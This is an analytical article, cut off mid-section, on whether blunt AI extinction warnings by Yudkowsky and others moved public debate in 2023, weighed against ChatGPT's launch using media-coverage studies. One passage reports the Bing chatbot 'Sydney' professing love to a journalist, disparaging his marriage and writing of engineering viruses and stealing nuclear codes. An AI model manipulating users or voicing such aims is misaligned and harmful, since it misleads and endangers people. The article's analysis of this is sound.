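# The attention defense of blunt AI doom messaging and the 2023 Overton window shift

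## The claim, and how AI extinction was discussed before ChatGPT

The attention defense is the argument that blunt warnings about human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whatever their faults of style, drew mass attention and so made the risk something people could discuss. It grew out of the events of 2023. Before that year, the idea that AI could kill everyone appeared mostly in specialist forums, a few university centres and the occasional quotation from a celebrity. During the year it reached front pages, a White House briefing and government summits. Some of the people who brought it there said without hedging that everyone would die and that the remedy was to stop building the technology. The defense is a reply to the many listeners, including some who shared the worry, who thought such messages overconfident, off-putting or bad for the cause.

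Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known of the blunt speakers. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI (2024), he had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but decided that this was completely wrong. By the same account, the institute turned around 2003 to alignment, the problem of giving such a system goals that are safe for people. In 2023 he presented his conclusion to a general audience in the TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

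### A claim with four links

A careful defender of blunt messaging starts with the years of caution before extinction reached the front page, and does not claim that Yudkowsky put it there single-handedly. Many people who worked on AI risk said something milder than what they believed, because they expected to be laughed at for saying how alarmed they were. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, describes members of the movement (which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good) talking of "global catastrophes" when they meant extinction, and its author admits to having done the same.

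Defenders think this caution reinforced itself. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill us all, listeners tend to treat the belief as shameful, and if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat, they are more likely to take it seriously. In the defenders' view, while everybody hedged, reporters had little reason to ask about extinction and politicians had no reason to answer. Somebody had to state the danger bluntly and endure ridicule before a respected scientist could say something more measured and a minister could repeat the scientist. On this account, the blunt speakers didn't have to persuade anyone, or even be right about the odds. They only had to make the question normal sooner, or more fully, than it would otherwise have become.

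That is a chain of four claims, and the defense fails if any of them does.

1. Blunt warnings reached many people. Traffic figures, audience sizes and surveys about where people first heard of the danger bear on this directly, which makes it the easiest of the four to check.
2. That reach made the subject discussable. Here the order of events matters, and so do the reasons people gave. A reporter, legislator or scientist who took up extinction after hearing a blunt warning, and mentioned the warning, is evidence for the claim. One who pointed to a new product or to a colleague's change of mind is evidence against it.
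3. This would not have happened anyway. Nobody can rerun 2023 without the warnings, so the evidence has to be indirect: what similar warnings did at other times, and what people who changed their minds remember about why. The main confounder, meaning another cause at work at the same moment, is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the company OpenAI released in November 2022.
4. Being discussable was worth having. Laws, research money and new recruits would count in favour, along with experiments in which blunt messages left audiences more willing to act. Backlash would count against, and so would a public that talks about the danger and then shrugs.

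The dispute is mostly about whether the shift would have happened without blunt messaging. MIRI had a strong motive to credit its own bluntness, but it divides the credit. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI linked the change in the public conversation to the release of ChatGPT, said it was pleasantly surprised by how people received Yudkowsky's interviews and articles, and wrote that public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, "seemed pivotal".

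The last claim needs evidence, even though nobody will deal with a danger that nobody can mention. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* describes a case in which attention came without the benefit. In 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, American activists adopted the slogan "Defund the Police" on the theory that a maximal demand would make moderate reforms look centrist. Republican strategists pinned the slogan on Democrats across the country, and moderate Democrats spent two years trying to distance themselves from a position most of them had never held. Polls found the slogan unpopular even among Black voters who strongly supported the policies behind it. One case from another field settles nothing about AI, but it does show that evidence of a message's reach is not enough to establish its benefit.

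### The window, the agenda and permission to speak

People on all sides of this dispute talk about the Overton window, usually without much attention to what Joseph Overton meant by it. Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank. In the mid-1990s, according to the center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on bills can influence policy. In the center's *Larry Reed and Joe Lehman on the Overton Window and Joe Overton*, a former colleague recalls that Overton mocked up a cardboard brochure with a sliding window, but it was too expensive to produce. Overton called his idea the window of political possibilities, and his colleagues named it after him following his death in 2003.

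Russell (2006), the Center's earliest published article on the idea for general readers, describes a vertical yardstick with every possible policy on an issue arranged along it from one extreme to the other. Only the policies within one stretch of the yardstick, the window, are politically possible at any given time, and an elected politician who supports a policy outside it risks losing office. Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan, where a politician in the 1980s could propose small changes to home-schooling rules but not charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run. As citizens heard about charter schools succeeding elsewhere, the window widened until candidates could support them and still win.

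The original Overton window covers policies that politicians can back, and the Mackinac Center still defines it that way. In arguments about AI, people usually use the term more loosely, to mean the range of positions a person can voice in public or in politics without being dismissed as fringe. If a senator discusses extinction on television when no senator would vote to halt AI development, the window has moved in the loose sense but hardly at all in Overton's. The attention defense needs only a shift in the loose sense, while Yudkowsky's own demand needs one in Overton's.

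The Center's account also fits poorly with the speed of the 2023 shift. It holds that politicians seldom move the window themselves, and that it moves mostly as a society's values and norms slowly evolve. A change within months suggests a shock, which could have been a piece of speech or a piece of technology, and the model doesn't help distinguish between them. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* complains that people treat a rough description as a causal theory and credit a frame or event with moving the window after the fact, while nobody writes up the many clever frames that vanished without effect. It favors the explanation that hedging achieved little and a technological shock moved the window, though the author concedes that this is also a hindsight story.

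Communication researchers have a better-tested idea for part of the process, called agenda-setting. It is the power of news coverage to determine which issues people think about, as distinct from what they conclude. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested it on the American presidential election of 1968. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes a later case from Texas, where the share of people who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. Public concern followed the pattern of newspaper coverage, with a correlation of 0.70 over two and a half years. The correlation was higher, at 0.78, for stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person, while stories about distant crimes, such as gang fights in New York, did not worry Texans much.

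A correlation doesn't show whether editors were leading their readers or following them. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) tested this with an experiment in which 48 news outlets ran stories on chosen policy subjects at randomly assigned times. Discussion of each subject on Twitter rose by about 63% of a normal day's volume, or some 13,000 extra posts over the week. So coverage does cause conversation, which supports the attention defense. The Texas figures were also strongest for threats close to home, and a message about the death of the listener's own children is about as close as a threat can get. But the mechanism works for any coverage. A hundred articles on what a chatbot can do will also get people talking about AI, and some of that talk will turn to what AI eventually leads to.

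Defenders lean hardest on the permission effect, in which people who already hold a view in private voice it once others have done so publicly. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of this to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. Each person in his model has a private preference *x* somewhere between 0 (keep the regime) and 1 (replace it). In choosing which side to support aloud, the person weighs the social rewards of belonging to that side against the discomfort of saying something insincere. The rewards grow with the side's apparent size. If *S* is the share of people who seem to support the opposition, a person comes out for it when

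*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* and *f* are the rewards for siding with the opposition and with the regime, and *N* is the satisfaction of speaking close to one's real opinion. When *S* rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so people with weaker convictions join the opposition, which raises *S* again.

The same small push can therefore have a large effect or none. For example, ten researchers might privately fear AI. The boldest will speak alone, a second will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. If the second researcher were slightly more timid and also waited for two colleagues, no one would join the first.

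Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, found the effect in an experiment with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. In 2016 Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area and Hillary Clinton had won the county inside it, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that Trump had won locally and others that Clinton had. They then offered everyone money to authorise a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Half the participants believed that their neighbours would see the decision. Among people who had read that Clinton won, significantly fewer authorised the donation when they thought others would see. Among people who had read that Trump won, that gap disappeared, entirely because more of them authorised it in public. Private behaviour did not change, so the news had affected what people would do in front of their neighbours without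 changing their opinions.

Defenders see the same pattern in 2023, with worried scientists in place of Pittsburgh's closet opponents of immigration. But the participants in Pittsburgh became willing to act openly on their views because an election showed them how many people around them probably agreed. A letter with a thousand signatures gives similar information, whereas one man announcing that everyone will die does not, and may even suggest that only eccentrics say such things. The experiment therefore fits open letters and joint statements better than it fits a lone blunt essay, unless the essay prompted people to sign. Kuran's model allows for that possibility, because it includes leaders who are unusually good at sensing and exposing how thin the support for the prevailing view is.

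### Warnings before November 2022

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, writes that the claim that AI could cause extinction circulated for years among researchers and on effective altruist forums but was largely absent from the floor of the US Senate. This is a fair account of politics but a misleading one of newspapers, which had been printing the claim, made by very famous people, for most of a decade before ChatGPT.

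The most quoted warning came in December 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Hawking stated the outcome about as plainly as he could, but he was answering a question about the new Intel system that helped him speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports no request to any government or company. It also quotes the entrepreneur Elon Musk calling AI "our biggest existential threat", and includes the view of the maker of a chatbot called Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for a decently long time.

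The best guide to the wider coverage is Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham. On 8 June 2023 she searched Nexis, a database of news articles, for "existential risk" together with AI or "artificial intelligence". Her search, reported in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023), found over 2,000 items in English since 2005, with an upturn from around 2017. About 200 of them came from UK newspapers, and she used these to trace who had said what. The earliest dates from 2007. In 2012 Cambridge University gained a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids nicknamed the centre for Terminator studies. In May 2014 Hawking and three fellow scientists wrote in the Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". In *Superintelligence*, published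 the same year, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines able to improve themselves could escape human control, and compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Musk's name appeared often from 2015 on.

Many of these warnings accompanied other news. The Hollywood film *Transcendence* prompted the Independent article, and Hawking's speech software prompted his BBC remark. In 2017 Musk spoke of existential risk while launching a company that makes brain implants, and the Financial Times repeated his line about "summoning the demon" when it reported that the AI company DeepMind had a program that taught itself the board game Go. Nerlich suggests that the upturn of those years came from advances in machine learning and growing ethical concern about algorithms. If she is right, the technology was already prompting the press to print warnings five years before ChatGPT,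 which slightly supports the skeptics.

Her figures support little more than that, because they only count uses of a phrase. Hawking's BBC interview, the best-known warning of the period, does not contain the words "existential risk", so the search would miss it even if the database held it. An article that mocks the idea counts the same as one that endorses it. The total runs up to June 2023, which includes the busiest months, and Nerlich gives no yearly numbers in her text. She dates the upturn to around 2017 in the text but to after 2018 in the caption to her graph. The figures still give a sense of scale. Two hundred British items in sixteen years is about one a month across every national paper, so the subject, though familiar, was rarely covered.

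The early alarm about AI extinction led to little political action. When prominent people did ask for something specific, it usually concerned dangers other than AI extinction. More than 1,000 scientists, including Hawking, signed an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and Musk and 115 other specialists made the same demand in 2017. The astronomer Martin Rees, a founder of the Cambridge centre, co-authored a House of Lords report on preparing for extreme risks of many kinds, and told the Sunday Telegraph in 2022 that human stupidity was the likelier threat. The most solid product of the early alarm may have been OpenAI. In December 2015 the Financial Times reported that Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others were worried enough about AI to announce a $1 billion non-profit project to develop it for everyone's benefit. That project released ChatGPT seven years later,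 which suggests that attention to a danger may not reduce it.

Yudkowsky was blunter than any of them in these years, but he addressed far fewer people. MIRI says that it had mostly spent its time on research and outreach to technical audiences, and that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed by the end of 2020. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He went further in two essays in 2022. One, posted on April Fools' Day, proposed "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. The other, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, set out point by point why he expected the first sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone. Both appeared on forums whose readers already knew the argument, and neither called for a halt to AI development, the demand that made him famous a year later. *AGI Ruin* assumed that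 humanity could not just decide against building the technology. MIRI says that until 2023 it had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement to stop.

### What the early record implies

By 2022, some of the world's most famous people had been telling newspaper readers for eight years that AI might wipe out humanity, but governments had not taken up the issue. Bluntness alone was not enough, and some who wanted the warnings to work recognized this at the time. In the spring of 2023, a post called *The Overton Window widens* collected examples of mainstream coverage. A commenter who had co-written one of the listed articles noted that Hawking, Bostrom and Musk had spoken out for close to a decade without changing common understanding. On May 1, 2023, according to the fact-checking site Snopes, the New York Post ran a story about Hawking's warning that AI could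 mean the end of the human race. Hawking had died in 2018, so this was an old quotation that had become news again without any change to its wording.

The inference is limited, because a cause that is insufficient by itself may still be necessary once other conditions are in place, as with the bold researcher whose effect depends on how timid the next colleague is. The early warnings may also have made the idea vaguely familiar, so that people were more receptive to later ones. Even *You aren't in charge of the Overton window*, which harshly criticizes years of strategic caution, acknowledges that most of the credibility-building in that period seems to have helped.

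Defenders answer more directly that the early warnings were occasional and asked for little. The record mostly supports them. Musk did call for regulation in 2017, in general terms, but Hawking gave his warning in answer to a question about software and then moved on. By contrast, the Mackinac Center's example of a window that moved is the campaign against drunk driving. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her daughter, and lobbied for a higher drinking age and lower blood alcohol limits. It took decades of such advocacy before all fifty states had tough penalties in law. Nobody had campaigned like that about AI extinction, and before 2023 nobody had given a mass audience the whole blunt message, which combines the flat prediction with the demand to stop. Hawking reached a mass audience but made no demand, while Yudkowsky made the prediction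 to a few thousand forum readers and had not yet made the demand.

But if the earlier warnings don't count against the defense because they were not fully blunt, then only warnings from 2023 onward can support it, and all of those came when ChatGPT was already in the news.

AI safety professionals still expected warnings about extinction to fail. Holly Elmore, who began organising the campaign group PauseAI US in 2023, recalls in *Overton window shift amnesia* that AI safety experts in Berkeley told her extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement and that politicians would not engage with it. She disagreed with them and may overstate what they said. But MIRI, which had more reason than most to be hopeful, was also surprised by how readily the public and policymakers listened.

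## ChatGPT's launch and the rise in AI coverage, November 2022 to May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, and it had over a million users within days. Skeptics of the attention defense say the launch alone would have prompted public discussion of AI's dangers. Whether they're right depends on how much coverage grew, when, and how much of the growth related to extinction.

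Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* reports a search of the online news database Media Cloud by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. Some reporters noticed ChatGPT at once, but online coverage only picked up in January and February 2023. In those weeks BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a chatbot with the same technology to its search engine Bing, and Google announced a competitor, Bard. So the surge followed competition between companies at least as much as the launch itself. Six months after the launch, chatbots were getting about as much coverage as Bitcoin had in 2021, when its price peaked.

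The Tow Center also searched an archive of American TV news and found that stations began airing stories about chatbots nearly every day in early 2023. The business channel CNBC aired the most, and CNN and Fox News gave ChatGPT more time than MSNBC did. Much of this coverage had little to do with danger, let alone extinction. CNN and Fox covered schools and jobs, and one Fox host called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon". In April 2023, after months of this coverage, about half the voters in a Fox News poll still said they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT.

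Coverage of AI was already rising before the pause letter of March 22 and Yudkowsky's TIME article a week later, so neither of them started the rise. This weakens the defense of blunt messaging only a little, because the defense is about what people felt able to say about AI rather than how often AI was in the news. It is harder to tell whether the products alone would have turned the conversation towards danger.

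### The Bing chatbot

They did so at least once, in February 2023. Microsoft presented the new Bing on February 7, and within ten days people were calling its chatbot "unhinged", according to Fortune (2023). The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and told testers who corrected it to change their attitude.

*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) appeared in the New York Times on February 16. It described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, told technology columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and said he wasn't happily married. According to Next Big Idea Club, the chatbot also wrote of wanting to engineer deadly viruses and steal nuclear codes, and wrote "I want to be alive." Fortune reported that the Times ran the exchange on its front page. Mollman (2023) described OpenAI and Microsoft hurrying to reassure the public.

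Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, describes the column as "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history". He is quoted in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of what its writer, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, calls the year of AI panic. Weiss-Blatt, who has no sympathy for extinction warnings, writes that coverage snowballed from there into a contest for headlines. Five days after the column appeared, Roose was a guest on a Ringer podcast (2023) whose host was convinced that AI would be one of the most important stories of the decade.

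A company released a product that behaved strangely in front of a journalist, and this unnerved a huge audience. No campaigner was involved. The episode is the best single piece of evidence that people could become alarmed about AI without Yudkowsky or anyone like him.

But the alarm was about manipulation, not extinction. Roose wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these systems, and now worried that they would learn to influence their users. The chatbot's talk of viruses and nuclear codes came closer to extinction, but readers encountered it as lurid output rather than as part of an argument that AI would kill them. The episode is therefore consistent with a defender's claim that Bing left a mass audience uneasy and that the blunt speakers then explained what there was to be uneasy about.

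### Six months on either side of the launch

The fullest measurement of how coverage changed comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They took a ranking of the most visited English-language news sites and excluded those that require a subscription, which left 18, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They then used Google to collect articles about AI from the six months before the launch and the six months after. They removed duplicates and articles that did not mention AI in the text, which left 5,846.

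The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The abstract describes this as a tenfold rise, but these figures, from the body of the paper, show a little more than a sixfold one. Some outlets had hardly covered the subject before the launch; only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before it. At most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mention ChatGPT by name. Google may favour recent pages in its results, which would exaggerate the growth somewhat, and the researchers had no good way to check this.

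To measure tone, the researchers ran every sentence that mentioned AI through software that labels semantic frames. A frame is a type of situation with roles for the participants. A sentence about artists warning against AI images, for example, triggers the frame "Warning", with the artists as speaker and the images as topic. The researchers then picked out by hand the frames related to danger, such as risk, theft, weapons and catastrophe. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. "Warning" had the largest relative increase, from 37 occurrences to 845, and its share of all frames roughly tripled.

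Danger frames appear in sentences where AI is the danger and in sentences where it protects against one, such as those about software that detects fraud. So two of the researchers read 400 sentences containing danger frames, half from each period, and judged what role AI played. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

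Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of this increase to specific abuses that a text generator makes easier, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Most of the rest came from sentences about unspecified threats. These rose from 13% to 28% of the sample by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's, which is between two fifths and half of the whole increase. This group could include extinction warnings as well as general unease, because a sentence saying that experts fear the dangers of AI doesn't specify which dangers.

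### More articles, or more alarming ones?

Far more articles about the dangers of AI appeared in the spring of 2023 than a year earlier, both because there were more articles about AI and because a larger share of them mentioned danger. The published figures are enough to estimate roughly how much each contributed.

- Before the launch: 132 articles a month × 37.7% ≈ 50 with a danger frame.
- After the launch: 842 × 44.8% ≈ 377.
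- After the launch, had the share not changed: 842 × 37.7% ≈ 317.

The monthly number of danger articles rose by 327. Growth in the volume of AI coverage would have added 267 of those, or roughly 82% of the rise, even with no change in tone. If only the tone had changed, there would have been about nine more danger articles a month.

Even the remaining 18% may slightly overstate the change in tone. The average article mentioned AI 8.8 times before the launch and 11.8 times after it, which gave the software more sentences in which to find a danger frame. The extra mentions can't be the whole explanation, because danger frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

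This table applies the same calculation to narrower measures. The last column shows what each item's later count would have been if the count had grown only as fast as AI coverage in general.

| Measure, from the counts of Ryazanov and colleagues | Before | After | After, at an unchanged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles a month with a danger frame | 50 | 377 | 317 |
| "Warning" frames | 37 | 845 | 280 |
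| "Catastrophe" frames | 65 | 442 | 493 |
| "Destroying" frames | 25 | 212 | 189 |
| "Killing" frames | 45 | 430 | 341 |
| Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence | 15 | 100 | 96 |

The row for warnings is the most favorable to the attention defense. Coverage volume explains only about 30% of the growth in warnings, and warnings, unlike chatbots, need somebody to give them. Something in those six months made people warn, or made reporters quote people who were warning, much more often than the extra coverage alone would predict. But the frame covers any warning by anyone, so a bank telling its customers about fake emails counts as much as a scientist predicting the end of humanity.

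The lower rows support the skeptics' view. Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can and is the subject of most extinction warnings, grew almost exactly in line with everything else. The three frames whose names sound most like extinction didn't shift by more than chance could explain, and "Catastrophe" fell slightly. None of these is a good measure of extinction talk, because a report on a drone strike could count toward all three frames, and an article can say that AI will wipe out humanity without using the term AGI. Still, if blunt warnings had transformed what the popular press wrote about AI by May 2023, at least one of these measures would probably have shown it.

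There were nearly seven times as many articles on AGI after the launch, even though the subject's share of AI coverage stayed flat. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that someone who reads only about AI might not notice this growth, while someone who reads the news at random will run into the subject far more often than before. This suggests that the Overton window, in its loose sense, could move without help from anyone's rhetoric, because an idea that used to appear occasionally stops sounding strange when it appears every week.

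### Why the 82% does not settle the matter

The figures compare everything before November 30 with everything after it. The second period includes ChatGPT, but also the Bing episode, the March 14 release of OpenAI's more capable model GPT-4, the pause letter, the TIME article and the first month of Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings. The figures therefore don't show that ChatGPT deserves 82% of the credit, or that the blunt warnings deserve at most the remaining 18%.

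The average for the later period doesn't show when the share of danger articles rose. Suppose that articles were spread evenly over the six months, about 61% of which had passed when the pause letter came out. The share could have jumped to 44.8% in December and stayed there, which would suggest that ChatGPT caused the rise. But the average would also be 44.8% if the share had stayed at 37.7% until the letter and then jumped to about 56%, which would make the warnings look far more important.

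It also makes little sense to divide credit for the volume of coverage into percentages for the products and the warnings, because an article could depend on both. Some of the 842 articles a month were about the warnings and would not have been written without them. The warnings in turn were partly about the products, since the letter asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

Ryazanov and colleagues say they do not establish formal causality between the release of ChatGPT and any change in language, although they think the release almost certainly caused the growth in the volume of coverage. They searched only for articles on free sites, so their collection includes neither Roose's column nor Yudkowsky's article, and can only reflect how other outlets responded to them. It also ends on May 31, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement.

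There is some reason to doubt that more coverage alone caused the 2023 shift. Coverage of AI had been growing for years before ChatGPT without becoming more alarmed. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found a strong increase in reporting on AI and largely positive evaluations of it. Something else must therefore have changed in 2023, but it need not have been a campaign. Technology that anyone could use to write a scam email was also new, and Ryazanov and colleagues found fraud in much of the later material.

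### How little of the coverage was about extinction

For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that did more than mention AI in passing. Three native speakers with doctorates in economics, computer science and political science divided the articles among themselves and sorted them by hand according to their central argument. In 31 articles, that argument concerned short-term risk, meaning concrete problems such as biased facial recognition. In 11, it concerned long-term risk, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. The other 32 made no central argument about risk.

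The number of articles rose steeply from January 2023. Most of the increase was in articles on short-term risk, while those on long-term risk increased more modestly. No politicians, campaigning organisations or computer scientists wrote about long-term risk, although computer science was the most common discipline among the academics. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the articles on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

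In their introduction, Bruinsma and colleagues write that fears of extinction had received much media attention since the pause letter, and they name Yudkowsky as one of the most influential voices. By their own count, little of this had reached Swedish opinion pages seven months after the letter. Eleven articles are too few to say much about a trend, and opinion pages depend on who chooses to write for them. Sweden is still a reasonable place to look for the effects of a message said to have spread everywhere, because it is a small country that reads a great deal of American news.

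On February 18, 2023, more than a month before the pause letter, the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten published a fairly blunt article accusing the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. It argued that systems like ChatGPT were only a small step from AGI and therefore a major threat to humanity's existence. Six days later the paper ran an opinion article whose title translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", co-written by Moa Johansson, one of the researchers on the Swedish study. (Another of the study's coders classified that article.) So Swedes were already arguing about ChatGPT in a daily newspaper, and about whether it was right to warn of extinction.

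American outlets had also begun covering AI risk. *The Overton Window widens*, posted on March 23, listed articles on the subject from the New York Times, CNBC and TIME, some of them explicit about human extinction. It appeared a day after the pause letter but six days before Yudkowsky's TIME article, so several editors already considered the subject respectable enough to print. This weakens the case for crediting his article in particular, but it doesn't rule out the influence of earlier blunt warnings.

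Extinction was also a minor theme in larger collections of articles. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GDELT, a database that monitors online news around the world, to find 1.2 million English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They were able to retrieve the full text of 42,853, from 168 outlets in 27 countries, and used a language model to identify the harms described. Broad social harms dominated everywhere, while existential risk came fifth out of six categories, ahead only of environmental risk. Existential risk had its highest share, 9.0%, in Europe and the Middle East.

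Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tracked the Wall Street Journal over a longer period. The share of its articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. A few weeks of warnings in the spring of 2023 could hardly explain two more years of growth, but continued improvement in the technology could. Shen sorted the articles into seven kinds of risk, and only four appeared often enough to track daily: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and economic harm. The four did not include the failure of AI systems themselves, the category closest to extinction risk, though its absence may be unsurprising in a business newspaper.

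On this evidence, extinction did not take over the news in 2023, though the year is often remembered that way. The attention defense is less affected, because it only requires that the subject became acceptable to discuss. A few percent of a very large number of articles is still a lot of articles, and a reporter needs only one respectable precedent to feel safe asking a minister about extinction. But the evidence makes it harder to argue that blunt warnings set the agenda in McCombs and Shaw's sense, since the press mostly directed people's attention to fraud, jobs, bias and the companies themselves.

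### The count that would separate the causes

These studies measure coverage of AI, ChatGPT, or risk in general, whereas the attention defense is about extinction. A weekly count of news articles from 2022 and 2023 that mention AI causing human extinction would test the defense much more directly, but none is easy to find.

In a 2024 article in Nature Human Behaviour, Fabrizio Gilardi and four colleagues found that generative AI drove a surge in AI news in 2023 and that 46% of the articles about it were negative (Hertie School, *Anita Gohdes*, 2024). They distinguish a narrative of existential risk from three rival narratives, one of which gives priority to immediate harms. These categories describe the sides in the argument well, but they don't show when one side gained ground.

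Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, had better data for this purpose, with 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They grouped words that occur in similar contexts into topics and tracked how common the topics were over time. The closest words to their newspaper topic "X-risk Campaigns" include both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", so it mixes extinction with the older campaign against killer robots. Their Twitter topic "Existential Risk" focuses more clearly on extinction, with "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out" among its closest words. But the posts end on April 20, 2023, because Twitter closed off researchers' access, so they don't cover the news of Hinton's departure from Google or anything later.

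Nerlich writes that ChatGPT led many experts to talk about existential risk with greater urgency. Skeptics share this view, and it may well be right, but a sixteen-year total can't confirm it.

The count would not be hard to make, since Media Cloud and GDELT both store articles by date. It should include the plain phrases reporters use, such as "human extinction" and "wipe out humanity", as well as "existential risk". For each week, it would give the number of AI articles that contain at least one of these phrases and their share of all AI articles. The competing explanations predict different results for this count.

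- If the products did the work, the number of extinction articles should rise with AI coverage in general, above all after ChatGPT, the Bing episode and GPT-4, and the share should stay roughly flat.
- If the blunt warnings did it, the share should jump in late March and stay high. The jump should also appear in articles that mention neither the pause letter nor Yudkowsky, because otherwise it only shows that the press covered a letter and an essay.
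- If eminent scientists did it, the share should move little until the start of May, when Hinton left Google.

Even this would leave the middle of the period hard to interpret, because GPT-4, the pause letter and the TIME article all appeared within fifteen days. Weekly figures would not separate their effects, so someone would have to count articles by day and read them to see what each reporter was responding to. An early April article that raises extinction and quotes Yudkowsky would be evidence for the defense, while one that starts from GPT-4's abilities and quotes no campaigner would be evidence against it.

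## Blunt warnings reach a mass audience, February to April 2023

On February 20, 2023, four days after Kevin Roose's column about the Bing chatbot, the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless released *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a 98-minute interview. In the episode notes, hosts Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman wrote that they had wanted to do an episode on AI and that the conversation had sent them into "an existential crisis", and they warned listeners that there was no going back.

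An undated saved copy of the YouTube page for Bankless (2023) shows 294,537 views. Some of those views may have come long after that spring, and the count excludes podcast app listeners, for whom no download figure is available. If each view had come from a different American adult, about one adult in 900 would have watched. That is a small share, but the show's regular audience followed cryptocurrency and had no particular reason to read forums about AI.

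Interest in chatbots preceded this interview too. ChatGPT is the first topic the hosts list after their introduction, and Yudkowsky joked in a follow-up session that Bing already had its partisans. A cryptocurrency show probably wouldn't have given an episode to AI alignment a year earlier. The interview seems less an independent cause of the shift than a case of a blunt speaker using curiosity that chatbots had created. A defender of blunt messaging can accept that ChatGPT got people asking where AI was heading, and that Yudkowsky then told them it was heading toward human extinction.

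His answer started an argument. The hosts put their audience's questions to him in a live session on Twitter, and according to *Transcript*, one listener saw a huge hole in his reasoning, because an AI would need people to act for it in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that it would use people only until it had built something faster. Readers of LessWrong, the forum he started, published *Full Transcript* of the original episode because it had "gotten a lot of traction". Some of them weren't persuaded, including one who wrote that hearing more from Yudkowsky only strengthened the conviction that he was wrong, and who found the hosts' objections very reasonable. On April 17 the podcast released a rebuttal by the economist Robin Hanson, Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023), and billed it as a "highly anticipated sequel". As the attention defense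 predicts, a show about money spent a second episode on whether AI would kill everyone, even though many listeners thought it wouldn't.

But these listeners heard the blunt warning without a demand they could take to a legislator. When Adams asked Yudkowsky about a remark that MIRI had given up hope but not the fight, he answered that people without good ideas should pursue their mediocre ones until the world ends. He made such a demand five weeks later.

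### The letter and the article

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. Its effect on people who were already worried about AI is easier to trace than its effect on the public, because there is no good count of how many people tried it that month or were alarmed by it. MIRI reports that some of its staff became more pessimistic because GPT-4 and the model before it were more impressive than they had expected. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, thought GPT-4 had a command of language that most experts had recently thought was decades away.

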